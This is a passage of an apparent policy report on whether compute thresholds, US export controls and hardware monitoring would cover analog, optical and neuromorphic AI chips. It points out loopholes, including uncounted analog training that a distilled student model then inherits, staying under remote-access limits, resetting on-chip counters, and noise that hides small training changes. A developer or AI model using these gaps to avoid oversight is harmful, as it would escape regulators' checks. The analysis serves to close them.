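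| | NorthPole | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cards | 16 | 1 |
| Requests processed together (batch size) | 28 | 1 |
| Total power | 672 watts | 700 watts |
| Tokens per second | 28,356 | 406 |
| Tokens per second per watt | 42.19 | 0.58 |

Kashif and colleagues conclude that NorthPole is about 73 times as energy-efficient and that a FLOP count can't show this. But NorthPole's operations can still be counted, because the chip is digital and the model is a transformer that calculates with integers. American laws explicitly include integer operations. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 6 billion in total, and NorthPole performed about 170 trillion operations per second in this test. Kashif and colleagues also suggest, from a rough estimate based on synaptic events, that NorthPole does about one-hundredth as many operations as the H100. That is hard to reconcile with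 the test, because the same transformer needs the same multiplications on both chips.

The efficiency comparison is also uneven, because NorthPole was processing 28 requests at once and the H100 only one. With a single request, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory again for every token and spends most of its time waiting. At 406 tokens per second, the H100 performed only about 2.4 trillion operations per second, or 0.25% of the peak speed in the Commission's examples. With 28 requests, it could use each weight 28 times per reading. If it could process all 28 in the same time as one, it would produce about 11,400 tokens per second, and NorthPole's advantage would shrink from 73-fold to 2.6-fold. A real GPU would slow down somewhat, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

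Even a fair comparison wouldn't support the claim about thresholds, because the legal thresholds are based on the number of operations used in training, and NorthPole only ran a finished model. Energy efficiency also doesn't reduce that number, so a chip that uses a hundredth of the energy still has to do 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train the trillion-parameter model. Cheaper training would probably bring more models above the threshold.

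Spiking networks could also fall below a threshold because they can run with fewer operations. In a network of a million neurons with 1,000 connections each, updating every connection once per millisecond takes 10^12 operations per second. If each neuron fires only ten times a second and the chip works only when a spike arrives, the network needs 10^10. The operations are still countable, by multiplying the number of spikes by the number of connections per neuron. But if this network were as capable as one that used 100 times as many operations, the threshold would be far too high for it.

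More efficient learning methods on GPUs cause the same difficulty, so this is a reason to adjust the threshold rather than stop counting compute. The EU Act allows the Commission to adjust its thresholds to account for better algorithms or hardware. So far, the pressure to do so has come from too many models exceeding the threshold, rather than too few. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments.

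Kashif and colleagues' argument is stronger for devices that keep learning in use (step D), because it is unclear when their training ends. The EU Act's explanatory text refers to computation before deployment, although the Commission expects developers to monitor compute throughout the model's life. California's law includes modifications that "the developer applies", wording that may not cover a device that adapts by itself at a customer's site.

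Suppose a million such devices each perform 10^20 learning operations in a year, for a total of 10^26. That total is a reasonable measure of the training behind a shared model if the devices combine what they learn. Otherwise, each device holds a separate model with its own, much smaller total. The laws don't specify how to treat either case.

### Digital training and the role of a first filter

These gaps matter little while developers train their models digitally. Feng and colleagues put Llama-3 on flash chips only after its full digital training. Adapting a model to analog hardware adds slightly to the count of digital operations. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters, Büchel and colleagues' retraining on 20 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10^20 operations, less than 1% of the 7.5 × 10^22 that the Commission calculates for the original training of a model this size. Training on a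 digital twin adds more if the twin simulates the device's physics in detail.

In the EU, the threshold is also only a first filter. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Conversely, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose such risks. An analog-trained model whose compute wasn't counted could therefore still fall under the law, but the duties would begin only when the Commission informed the developer of its decision. By contrast, the developer of a model above the threshold may have to notify the Commission before training has finished.

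The American state laws depend more heavily on the compute threshold because their definition of a frontier model has no alternative based on capability. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covers, but lawmakers replaced this power with yearly recommendations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to change the law to adopt them. In New York, yearly reports that can recommend changes begin in 2028 under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

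If training on analog hardware goes uncounted, distillation could let ordinary digital models avoid the threshold too. Suppose a developer trains a trillion-parameter teacher entirely on analog hardware and nobody counts the operations. The teacher then generates 10^12 tokens of private text, which the developer uses to train a digital student with 10^11 parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Under the EU guidelines, generating the text adds about 2 × 10^24 to the student's total if the teacher's analog operations count, but the teacher's own training adds nothing. The student therefore stays well below the EU threshold of 10^25. New York's original text also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment removed that rule.

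### What could replace the count?

Under California's law, the yearly review of its definitions should consider whether developers can tell before training if they are covered, whether that decision is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. The alternatives to counting digital operations meet these criteria to different degrees.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can outsiders check it? | Usable for physical oscillators? |
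|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent operations | Yes | Partly, from the model's design and training data | Only with an agreed way to simulate them |
| Training energy | Roughly | Yes, with power meters | Yes |
| Training cost | Roughly | Yes, with access to accounts | Yes |
| Company revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Yes |

Counting equivalent operations would require the smallest change. A law could include work done on other hardware and count the operations from the model's design, as the Commission's guidelines already allow. This would work well for crossbars and optical meshes, but for oscillators the count would still depend on which simulation is used.

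Kashif and colleagues suggest that makers of chips for small devices publish the energy used per inference on a standard test. They cite about 0.0025 millijoules for Intel's Loihi 2 to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules for a GPU. These figures measure efficiency on an easy task and are almost no guide to how capable a model is.

The total energy used in training is closer to what regulators want to know, but no single energy limit would suit both GPUs and far more efficient hardware. At 700 watts per chip, the 56 million H100-hours calculated above use about 39 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling or other equipment. If regulators set the limit there, a developer with hardware 100 times as efficient could do 10^28 operations before reaching it. If they lowered the limit 100-fold, it would also apply to GPU models trained with only 10^24 operations.

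A cost limit has a similar weakness. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, but on hardware ten times cheaper they would cost about $11 million. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, required both 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million. According to the California State Assembly, the bill based the cost on average cloud prices, but a one-of-a-kind analog machine has no average cloud price. Requiring both conditions can also reduce the number of models covered but not increase it. An Illinois bill made the cost limit an alternative to the compute threshold, so it could cover an expensive model even if nobody could count its operations.

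A revenue test doesn't depend on the hardware. But in the state laws, the $500 million test applies only to developers whose models have already crossed 10^26 operations, so it can't bring in a model that the operation count missed. Used alone, a revenue test would cover large companies with harmless models and miss a well-funded start-up that has no sales yet.

Measured capability is closest to the purpose of the laws, but test results come late and depend on how well evaluators bring out what a model can do. On non-digital hardware, scores also depend on the chip. Llama-3 did much worse at mathematics on the flash cluster than on digital hardware, so a developer could present a low analog score for a model whose digital copy is much more capable. Regulators could prevent this at steps A and B by also testing the digital master copy. At steps C and D, they would have to test the devices,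 which may hold the only full version of the model.

Combining triggers would cover more cases than any single trigger. A threshold measured in equivalent operations could give early notice for most hardware, and a power to designate models by capability could cover models whose operations cannot be meaningfully counted. The EU already has this power, but the American states would have to pass legislation to add it.

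## Would export controls cover these chips?

US export controls would cover an analog or optical AI chip only if it is fast enough and, on the most natural reading of the rules, contains a digital processor. Most hybrid chips contain one. Microsoft's and Lightmatter's optical processors are too slow to be covered. ACCEL, a Chinese research chip, has a reported speed above the limits, but it can't run a language model because most of its operations are fixed when it is made. The wording of the rules therefore matters mainly for later generations of chips. A much older entry in the controls names neural and optical computers, but its definitions fit few current designs.

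### How the rules measure a chip

AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the US control list, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out in full. The Bureau is the Commerce Department's export control agency. Its measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP),

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

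added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 counts it as two operations, as most datasheets do. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies.

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its performance density is TPP divided by its area of 814 square millimetres, or 19.4.

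| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The entry exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. The density tests are meant to cover smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

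The formula gives low numbers for the machines described earlier. Lightmatter's optical processor performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 1,048, below every limit in the table. Microsoft's optical computer does 256 multiplications every 20 nanoseconds with 9-bit weights, so its TPP is about 0.23, roughly 20,000 times too low.

### Does "digital processing units" leave analog chips out?

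Both categories cover integrated circuits "having one or more digital processing units" that reach the limits. A chip that computed only with light or oscillations would have no such unit, so the entry would not apply to it at any speed. The control list's examples of integrated circuits include optical ones, so a chip isn't excluded just for being optical.

Hybrid chips are harder to classify. On a narrow reading, only their digital units count towards the limits. But the formula adds up "all processing units", without the word "digital", which allows a broader reading. On that reading, a single digital processor brings the chip under the entry, and its analog arrays then count towards the total.

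A note to the entry names "in-memory processors" among the chips it covers. This supports the broader reading, because a crossbar is an in-memory processor. But engineers also build digital in-memory processors, and the note could refer only to those.

Kashif and colleagues include export controls among the FLOP-based rules that could overlook neuromorphic hardware. IBM's digital NorthPole doesn't pose this problem, because TPP includes integer multiplications. Spiking chips are a less clear case, because a chip can respond to a spike by adding the connection's weight to a total, and its maker could argue that it never multiplies anything. The maker of an oscillator chip could make a stronger version of this argument, since the chip's couplings act through the sine of a phase difference. Under a literal reading of the formula, the chip's TPP could be zero.

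### How many bits is a voltage?

Suppose a hybrid chip has 128 crossbars, each with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and every crossbar completes ten million passes per second. The chip then does 335.5 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second, or 671 trillion operations. Its legal status depends on the bit length:

| Bit length taken from | Bits | TPP | Result if the analog arrays count |
|---|---|---|---|
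| The input converters | 8 | 5,369 | Controlled |
| The intended weight levels | 4 | 2,684 | Depends on density |
| The accuracy of the stored weights, as on the flash cluster | 2.4 | 1,611 | Depends on density |

The rule uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication. The voltage that enters the array has no bit length, but it comes from an 8-bit number, so 8 bits is the most natural value to use.

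This answer is less certain for chips that feed in an 8-bit number one bit at a time. The eight passes cut the example chip's speed to 84 trillion operations per second and its TPP to 671, well below the limits. If each pass instead counts as a separate multiplication of a 1-bit input by a 4-bit weight, the TPP is 2,684. When a chip supports several bit lengths, the Bureau uses the one with the highest TPP, but it isn't clear that these two ways of counting operations qualify as different bit lengths.

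Performance density is TPP divided by die area, counting only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised type that chipmakers generally use at 16 nanometres and below. A chip made entirely on an older process has no area to divide by, so apparently only the 4,800 TPP limit can apply to it. If its designer adds a modern digital die of 100 square millimetres, the same TPP of 2,684 gives a density of 26.8, which puts the chip in the strictest category. A large analog die next to the digital one would not lower the density.

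### The entry for neural and optical computers

The US control list had an entry for unusual computers long before it had one for AI chips. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012), entry 4A004 lists systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers, with no minimum speed. The entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, not including China, that agree on common lists of sensitive goods and write them into their own laws. The Federal Register (2018) includes 4A004 among 50 entries that the US revised after the group's 2017 meeting.

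All three terms have legal definitions. A neural computer imitates neurons and has hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections based on earlier data. An optical computer represents data with light, and its logic elements are directly coupled optical devices.

| Machine | Neural computer? | Optical computer? |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbar that receives fixed weights from a file | Doubtful, since it doesn't learn | No |
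| Crossbar that adjusts its own cells | Probably | No |
| Intel's Loihi 2, a digital chip that can learn | Probably | No |
| Lightmatter's processor | Doubtful | Doubtful, because electronics add up the products |
| Microsoft's optical computer | Doubtful | Doubtful, because analog electronics sit between the optical steps |
| Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' three-layer optical chip | Arguable, because it took part in its own training | The closest fit |

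It is debatable whether even the closest definition applies, because an interferometer that multiplies by 0.37 isn't a logic element in the usual sense. The definition of a neural computer depends on whether the machine learns, so it can cover a small digital chip that learns and exclude a large analog one that doesn't.

In 2012 the reasons for control were national security and anti-terrorism, and shipments worth up to $5,000 could go to some countries without a licence. *Classification Details*, a summary of the current list, adds regional stability, which is also a reason for controlling AI chips. This addition came from the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which added a paragraph marked ".z" to several older entries for items that "also meet or exceed the performance parameters in 3A090". The Bureau's 2025 text refers to such a paragraph in 4A004.

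4A004.z could partly close the gap left by the word "digital" in 3A090, because it refers to 3A090's performance numbers without mentioning digital processing units. An all-optical machine with a TPP of 4,800 could therefore fall outside 3A090 but under 4A004.z, provided it meets the definition of an optical computer. A fast crossbar with fixed weights might be covered by neither entry.

### Renting computing power from abroad

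The November 2026 rule on remote access relies on the same chip definitions. The Bureau wanted to stop companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo from renting computing power they can't buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know covered chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s. Data centres linked into one system count together.

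The rule covers the chips in 3A090 (except those in its paragraph on memory), computers that contain them, and related .z items. A data centre that used only other chips would need no licence under the rule, however much computing power it rented out. An operator with 700 H100s would provide about 11.1 million TPP, just under the limit. If only covered chips count towards the total, the operator could add optical processors and stay below the limit.

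The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites concern about computing power for "training or running" advanced models, so hybrid analog chips are relevant even though developers still train large models digitally. The same rule removed the control list's entry for AI model weights, which the government had never enforced. A foreign company with unrestricted analog chips would still need trained weights to load into them, but that entry no longer restricts their export.

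### What the manufacturing argument depends on

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), governments focus on computing power because they can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. Their ability to deny access depends on how hard the chips are to make.

Advanced AI takes an enormous number of operations, so developers need chips that can do them without using too much money or electricity. Digital chips have achieved this mainly by packing in more and smaller transistors. Printing the smallest transistors in volume takes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and very few manufacturers can run a factory that uses them. A government that controls exports of both the machines and the finished chips can therefore keep a country short of computing power. Ansari points out that the controls also depend on someone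 being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and notice when it is diverted through a third country, but they provide no way to do either.

Analog and optical chips could make speed depend less on small transistors. The flash cluster's analog die uses a 28-nanometre process, which Chinese factories already use for mass production. Optical chips gain even less from small features, because their light guides are typically hundreds of nanometres wide.

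Older processes also attract less scrutiny. US rules require chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a unless an approved designer vouches for it or the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption covers the 16/14-nanometre generation and more advanced ones, so a 28-nanometre analog die alone wouldn't trigger it. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, which doesn't affect chips that don't trigger it.

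The argument still has a gap because nobody has shown that a chip made on an older process can do the work of an advanced GPU. Lightmatter's processor performs about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with a peak of about 1.4 trillion for the H100 at the same number of bits. The optical processor also depends on electronics, and Lightmatter says its package has about 50 billion transistors, far above the 30 billion in the rule.

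In a hybrid system, analog chips would let a limited supply of digital chips serve more users. Suppose a company can obtain only 1,000 advanced GPUs, and analog chips do 90% of the work of running its models. Export controls would still limit how many users the company could serve, but that limit would be ten times higher. As long as training stays digital, the controls would limit it as tightly as before.

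Other parts of the supply chain could become points of control:

| Part | Why these machines need it | Existing control |
|---|---|---|
| Converters | They connect analog arrays to digital circuits | Entries for fast or precise converters |
| Memory | Language models need digital storage for earlier tokens | 3A090.c, for stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |
| Packaging | It joins analog or optical dies to digital ones | US approval of packaging companies, for advanced logic chips |
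| Lasers | They supply the light for most optical processors | China requires export licences for indium phosphide, a common laser material |

The converter controls would miss many crossbars. The 2012 list has an entry for hybrid computers whose converters have at least 32 channels, 14 bits plus a sign bit, and 200,000 conversions per second. A large crossbar easily has enough channels and speed, but 8-bit converters aren't precise enough. Optical processors are more likely to need converters fast enough to fall under a separate entry, because light can carry new values billions of times a second. The US and China could each restrict the other's supply of lasers or the materials used to make them. China is the largest producer of indium and has restricted exports of indium phosphide, which is used in lasers, since February 2025.

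### Chinese research chips

In 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University reported in *Nature* that ACCEL, a chip combining optical and analog electronic computing, reached 4,600 trillion operations per second. Its electronic part used a 180-nanometre process, which was advanced around 2000. If the TPP formula applied to ACCEL, even a bit length of 2 would give a TPP of 9,200, almost twice the limit for the strictest category.

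But most of these operations happen in an optical pattern that is fixed when the chip is made. Light passes through the pattern very quickly and always undergoes the same transformation. In one test, ACCEL sorted photographs into three classes with 82% accuracy. A user can't load a language model into the fixed pattern, so ACCEL's speed figure isn't comparable with the speed of a programmable GPU.

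In 2025, a Peking University team reported in *Nature Electronics* that it had used resistive memory chips from a commercial factory to solve systems of equations with 24-bit precision. Each memory cell holds only 3 bits, so the method reaches the higher precision by repeating a rough analog calculation and correcting the remaining error each time. The team estimated that the approach could have 1,000 times the throughput of leading digital processors at the same precision. The experiment used 16-by-16 matrices. An 8-billion-parameter language model has about 31 million times as many entries as one of these matrices, and running it mostly involves multiplying by matrices rather than solving equations.

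Both results show serious Chinese expertise in hardware that doesn't depend on the most advanced factories, but they are poor evidence of how much AI computing China can supply. To estimate that, analysts would need to know how many chips a factory delivers, how many weights each chip holds, and how much useful work a complete system, including its digital parts, does per day.

### Would early controls help?

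In October 2024 the leaders of the US House of Representatives' select committee on China pressed the Commerce Department to examine Chinese work on silicon photonics and whether export controls should address it. But silicon photonics is much broader than optical computing. Manufacturers use the same factories and components to make the optical links that connect ordinary servers.

A control on the technology as a whole would burden telecommunications companies, data centres and university groups whose chips can't yet run a useful model. Export rules can also apply when a laboratory shares unpublished designs with a foreign researcher. They generally don't apply to published research, so foreign competitors could still read about the main advances. China already has the relevant expertise and older factories, so denying it early prototypes would probably achieve little.

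The case for acting early is that controls work best while few companies can make the product. Ansari warns that this period is already ending for digital chips. If many factories learn to make competitive analog chips before governments act, there may be no small group of suppliers left to regulate.

A performance limit would address this concern with little burden on research. The Bureau could delete "digital" from 3A090, state that the input converter sets the bit length of an analog multiplication, and define performance density for older processes. Microsoft's and Lightmatter's machines would remain well below the limits, but ACCEL might not, because the rule uses the highest speed a manufacturer advertises. Counting only multiplications whose weights a user can change would remove most of ACCEL's total, while a programmable chip of the same speed would still need a licence.

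## Could monitoring and verification be built into these machines?

Most of the monitoring that researchers have proposed for GPUs could also work on hybrid analog chips, because a digital controller still starts each calculation and digital circuits still carry its inputs and results. But methods that count operations would need new conversion rules, and methods that check a calculation by repeating it would become less sensitive. On a machine that computes with light or oscillations from start to finish, an outsider could record little more than what went in, what came out and how long it ran.

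### Twenty mechanisms and what they depend on

Ansari lists 20 hardware-level mechanisms for monitoring AI computing, verifying claims about it or enforcing rules, and rates each from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings cover chips for large neural networks but not neuromorphic or optical hardware. The table groups the mechanisms by what they depend on.

| Depends on | Mechanisms | Ansari's ratings | Effect of analog hardware |
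|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records, other records and inspections | Cloud billing data, customer identity checks, chip registries, site inspections, cloud access control, export controls, compute licences, controls on chipmaking equipment | Mostly deployable now | Small, if the rules and registries include these chips |
| Power use | Power monitoring | Deployable for coarse detection | Weaker if hardware becomes much more efficient |
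| Digital counters | Workload classification, on-chip metering | Classification is deployable where customers cooperate; metering needs research | Counters miss the analog work |
| Secure processors | Location tracking, trusted execution environments, FlexHEG claims, remote attestation, multi-party approval, networking limits, off-switches, remote disabling | Mostly need research or are speculative | They can control the machine but can't vouch for its analog values |
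| Repeatable computation | Proof of training | Needs research | Noise forces a wider tolerance |

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement about the program it runs. Remote attestation means sending such a statement to an outsider. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) is a design for a tamper-resistant monitoring processor.

Records work much the same for any machine. A cloud company's bill for an analog computer would show the customer's name and the hours used, as it does for a GPU. A registry of chip owners is harder to keep complete. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one that starts at the factories, and counted fewer than two dozen in the world that could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. A registry that covered only those factories would miss the flash cluster's analog dies, which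 are made at 28 nanometres.

Workload classifiers would need new training data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. Another proposed sign is the share of a chip's instructions that perform multiply-accumulate steps. A crossbar does these steps without an instruction for each one, so a hybrid chip training a network could appear to be doing mostly other work.

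### How metering works on a digital chip

Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. The cheapest would adapt counters that GPUs already have. Nvidia's H100 records its floating-point operations, memory accesses and power use, but engineers built these counters for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware may be able to tamper with them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip runs. When the allowance runs out, the block stops the logic it controls until it receives a new signed licence. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.

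*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes FlexHEG, a design that puts the monitoring in a separate "guarantee processor" sealed in the same enclosure as the AI chip. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip pass through an interlock that the guarantee processor controls. The processor could draw on the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use, and then sign a statement such as "this model took less than 10^25 operations to train" without revealing the model.

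If each chip in a cluster kept only a running total of operations, some operations could be counted twice. Suppose chip 1 does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. Chip 1 would add the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each chip instead keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and sends this list with its data. The receiver keeps the higher count for each chip, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes.

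Nobody has built and attack-tested the security blocks or the full FlexHEG design. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years until enough chips have them.

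### What a meter could see on a hybrid chip

The natural way to measure a crossbar's computation is to count its conversions between digital and analog signals. A 512-by-512 array makes 1,024 conversions and performs 524,288 operations per pass, or 512 operations per conversion, so a meter could count conversions and multiply by 512 to get the number of operations.

This estimate can be too high or too low. A layer with 300 inputs and 300 outputs needs 600 conversions, which the meter would count as 307,200 operations, although the layer needs only 180,000. If a designer connects three full arrays with no converters between them, the number of conversions stays at 1,024 and the meter misses two-thirds of the operations. Microsoft's optical computer goes round its loop about nine times before it reads out an answer, so a count based on readouts would capture only about a ninth of its multiplications.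 A regulator would therefore need a separate conversion factor for each chip design, and perhaps for each way of using it.

Counting writes to the array's cells could distinguish training from use, which is hard to do on a GPU by counting operations alone. Training in the array rewrites the cells constantly, while running a finished model doesn't. A write counter would miss training in small digital matrices next to the array, and it would have to allow for rewrites that correct drift. It also wouldn't work for optical chips that receive their weights as a continuous stream.

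The FlexHEG design's counting scheme would have to change for these chips. It begins by switching each AI chip off and on again to erase any stored data, then sets the count to zero. Flash and phase-change cells keep their contents without power, so a developer could train a model for a while, restart the machine and continue from the same weights with a fresh count. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would have to erase or read out the cells before each reset, or carry the old count forward.

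A secure processor can sign a record of the file that the controller sent to an analog array, but it can't confirm what the array's cells hold. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor check the main chip by recalculating a random sample of the chip's results, and they warn that hidden internal state makes such checks difficult. The exact conductances of a crossbar's cells are also hidden state. The flash cluster's weights have errors of 15%, so a check that rarely raises false alarms would have to accept output errors of up to three standard deviations, or about 45% of the usual output size.

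Measuring each chip's errors and comparing later results with that chip's profile would allow a much tighter check, because the tolerance would only have to cover drift and read noise. Someone the inspector trusts has to take the measurement. Otherwise, an operator could alter the weights beforehand and pass the changes off as manufacturing errors.

### What remains on a free-running machine

A physical oscillator network runs continuously rather than in steps, so it has no converters between steps. Its controller would still load the couplings, start the run and read the final phases, and a guarantee processor could log all three. The log would show that training is under way if training changes the couplings through this controller, but if the devices adjust their own couplings, it would show only inputs and outputs.

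Running time is the simplest measure of how much computing such a machine has done. Recording it requires a clock and a seal, and the measure works even where there is no agreed definition of an operation. But it would miss differences in speed. If a new generation of oscillators settles ten times faster, an hour of running time covers ten times as much computing. Microsoft's optical computer also spends most of each run sampling the result to reduce noise, so an operator who accepted noisier answers could get up to 35 times as many in the same running time.

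These limits affect some enforcement proposals more than others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes combining chip registries with caps on the number of operations and offline licensing, under which a chip needs a valid licence to keep working. An oscillator machine performs no definite number of operations to cap. A licence for a fixed number of hours would still work if the owner can't bypass the chip's digital controller. Bypassing it may be easier than bypassing the security blocks proposed for GPUs, because those sit inside the logic that does the computing, whereas an oscillator chip's controller could be a separate part that the owner can replace.

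### Power use

Large training runs draw a lot of electricity for weeks. Inspectors can detect this without access to the chips, using electricity meters or infrared cameras that pick up the heat. Ansari says power monitoring can be deployed today to find large clusters. Power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives its false-positive rate.

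Inspectors can estimate the number of operations from the energy used if they know what hardware is running. An H100 at half its peak speed does about 7 × 10^11 operations per joule. Chips like this drawing 100 megawatts for 30 days would do about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold.

With hardware 100 times as efficient, the same work would need only 1 megawatt. Inspectors who assumed the site contained GPUs would estimate 1.8 × 10^24 operations, below even the EU threshold. The site would also no longer stand out as a large data centre, since many factories and ordinary computer rooms use a megawatt. Suppose a country has 50 sites that each draw 100 megawatts and 5,000 that each draw 1 megawatt, and inspectors wrongly flag 2% of innocent sites. Searching the large sites would produce about one false alarm, while searching the small ones would produce about 100.

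Developers still train large models on digital chips, and current efficiency claims for the new hardware concern inference and are mostly projections. If the digital parts of a hybrid machine still needed 5% of the original power, the 100-megawatt workload would draw at least 5 megawatts. Developers may also use the saved power for more computing. A developer that kept using 100 megawatts would be as visible as before, but inspectors could underestimate its computing 100-fold.

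A small training run can already be hard to detect from its power use. Ansari cites 3,600 kilowatt-hours per day for training the language model BLOOM, an average of 150 kilowatts. On hardware 100 times as efficient, the same run would draw 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as a portable heater.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Shavit's 2023 proposal would let inspectors verify how a developer trained a model without repeating the whole run. At random moments, each chip's firmware saves a copy of the weights in its memory and records a hash of it. The developer keeps a full record of the training, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the weights. Inspectors later choose a few segments of the record, start from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, and repeat the training steps. They accept a segment if

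‖W_end − W'_end‖ < ε

where W_end is the developer's checkpoint at the end of the segment, W'_end the inspectors' result, and ε a small tolerance. The bars stand for the overall distance between two sets of weights.

The inspectors also need to find chips that took part in the run, and faster chips make this harder. Shavit calculated that for a developer with 100,000 H100s, about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations within a month of its end. Such a run would occupy about 4,000 chips for a year. If each chip did 100 times as much work, 40 chips would be enough, and inspectors would need to do about 6,000 inspections a year to have the same chance of catching the run.

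A tolerance is necessary even for GPUs because rounding differs between them. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001. The exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0 because it loses the small numbers when adding them to the large ones.

Differences of this kind follow fixed rules, so engineers can remove them or calculate their maximum size. Badash and colleagues worked out how several Nvidia GPUs round and add, and wrote software that reproduces their matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor. An auditor only has to know which GPU the developer used. *Verde* (2025) takes another route and fixes the order of operations so that different GPUs agree. For a chip that adds numbers in pairs, *DTX* (2026) gives a maximum rounding error for a sum of K numbers,

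error ≤ ⌈log₂ K⌉ × u × Σ|x_i|

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding and the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,024 numbers the factor in front is 10. Adding them one after another gives a factor of 1,023.

When nobody has worked out the exact rounding, inspectors can measure how much honest runs differ. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, score a repeated segment by

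e = ‖W'_end − W_end‖ / ‖W'_end − W_start‖

which is the mismatch at the end divided by the distance the weights moved during the repeat. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest score among the verifier's own honest repeats. For small image classifiers, whose GPU calculations don't repeat exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

A loose tolerance can let a fabricated training run pass. In one such run, training stopped 35 steps into a 50-step segment but was reported as complete. The segment scored 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 in that case, so it passed. No network in these tests had more than about 500,000 parameters.

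Analog noise would make the problem worse. If a developer skips a segment and submits the starting weights as the final ones, the score is exactly 1. With a tolerance of ten times the honest error, this submission passes once honest repeats differ by more than 0.1. Catching it would require a smaller safety margin, which would mean rejecting more honest developers.

Repeating a segment many times helps only up to a point. Suppose noise shifts the end of every run by 0.3 times the distance the weights moved. The original and one repeat then typically differ by √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42. Averaging n repeats gives

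√(0.3² + 0.3²/n)

which never falls below 0.3, because the original run happened only once and its noise is part of the record. Any change to the training that moves the weights by much less than this would probably go unseen, whether it is an accident or a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.

Drift, wear and device variability make a repeated training run differ even more from the original. If the repeat uses the same device, its cells have aged since the first run, and if it uses another device, that device has different flaws. Inspectors could compare general statistics of the training run instead of exact weights, but that is a weak substitute. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated parts of runs by copying statistics from genuine training and adding a little noise. When their statistical detectors compared a fabricated run with an honest one, they ranked the fabricated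 run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hybrid training could keep part of the precision. Wu and colleagues designed a machine that calculates weight changes digitally. If a machine like this recorded its converters' outputs, inspectors could repeat the digital calculations exactly. They would need a tolerance only for each separate analog multiplication, so noise would not build up over a whole segment. The recordings would be large, so a guarantee processor might keep them only for segments it picks at random. If a model is trained digitally and then loaded into analog chips, inspectors can check its training as they would for any other digital model.

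### Variability as a fingerprint

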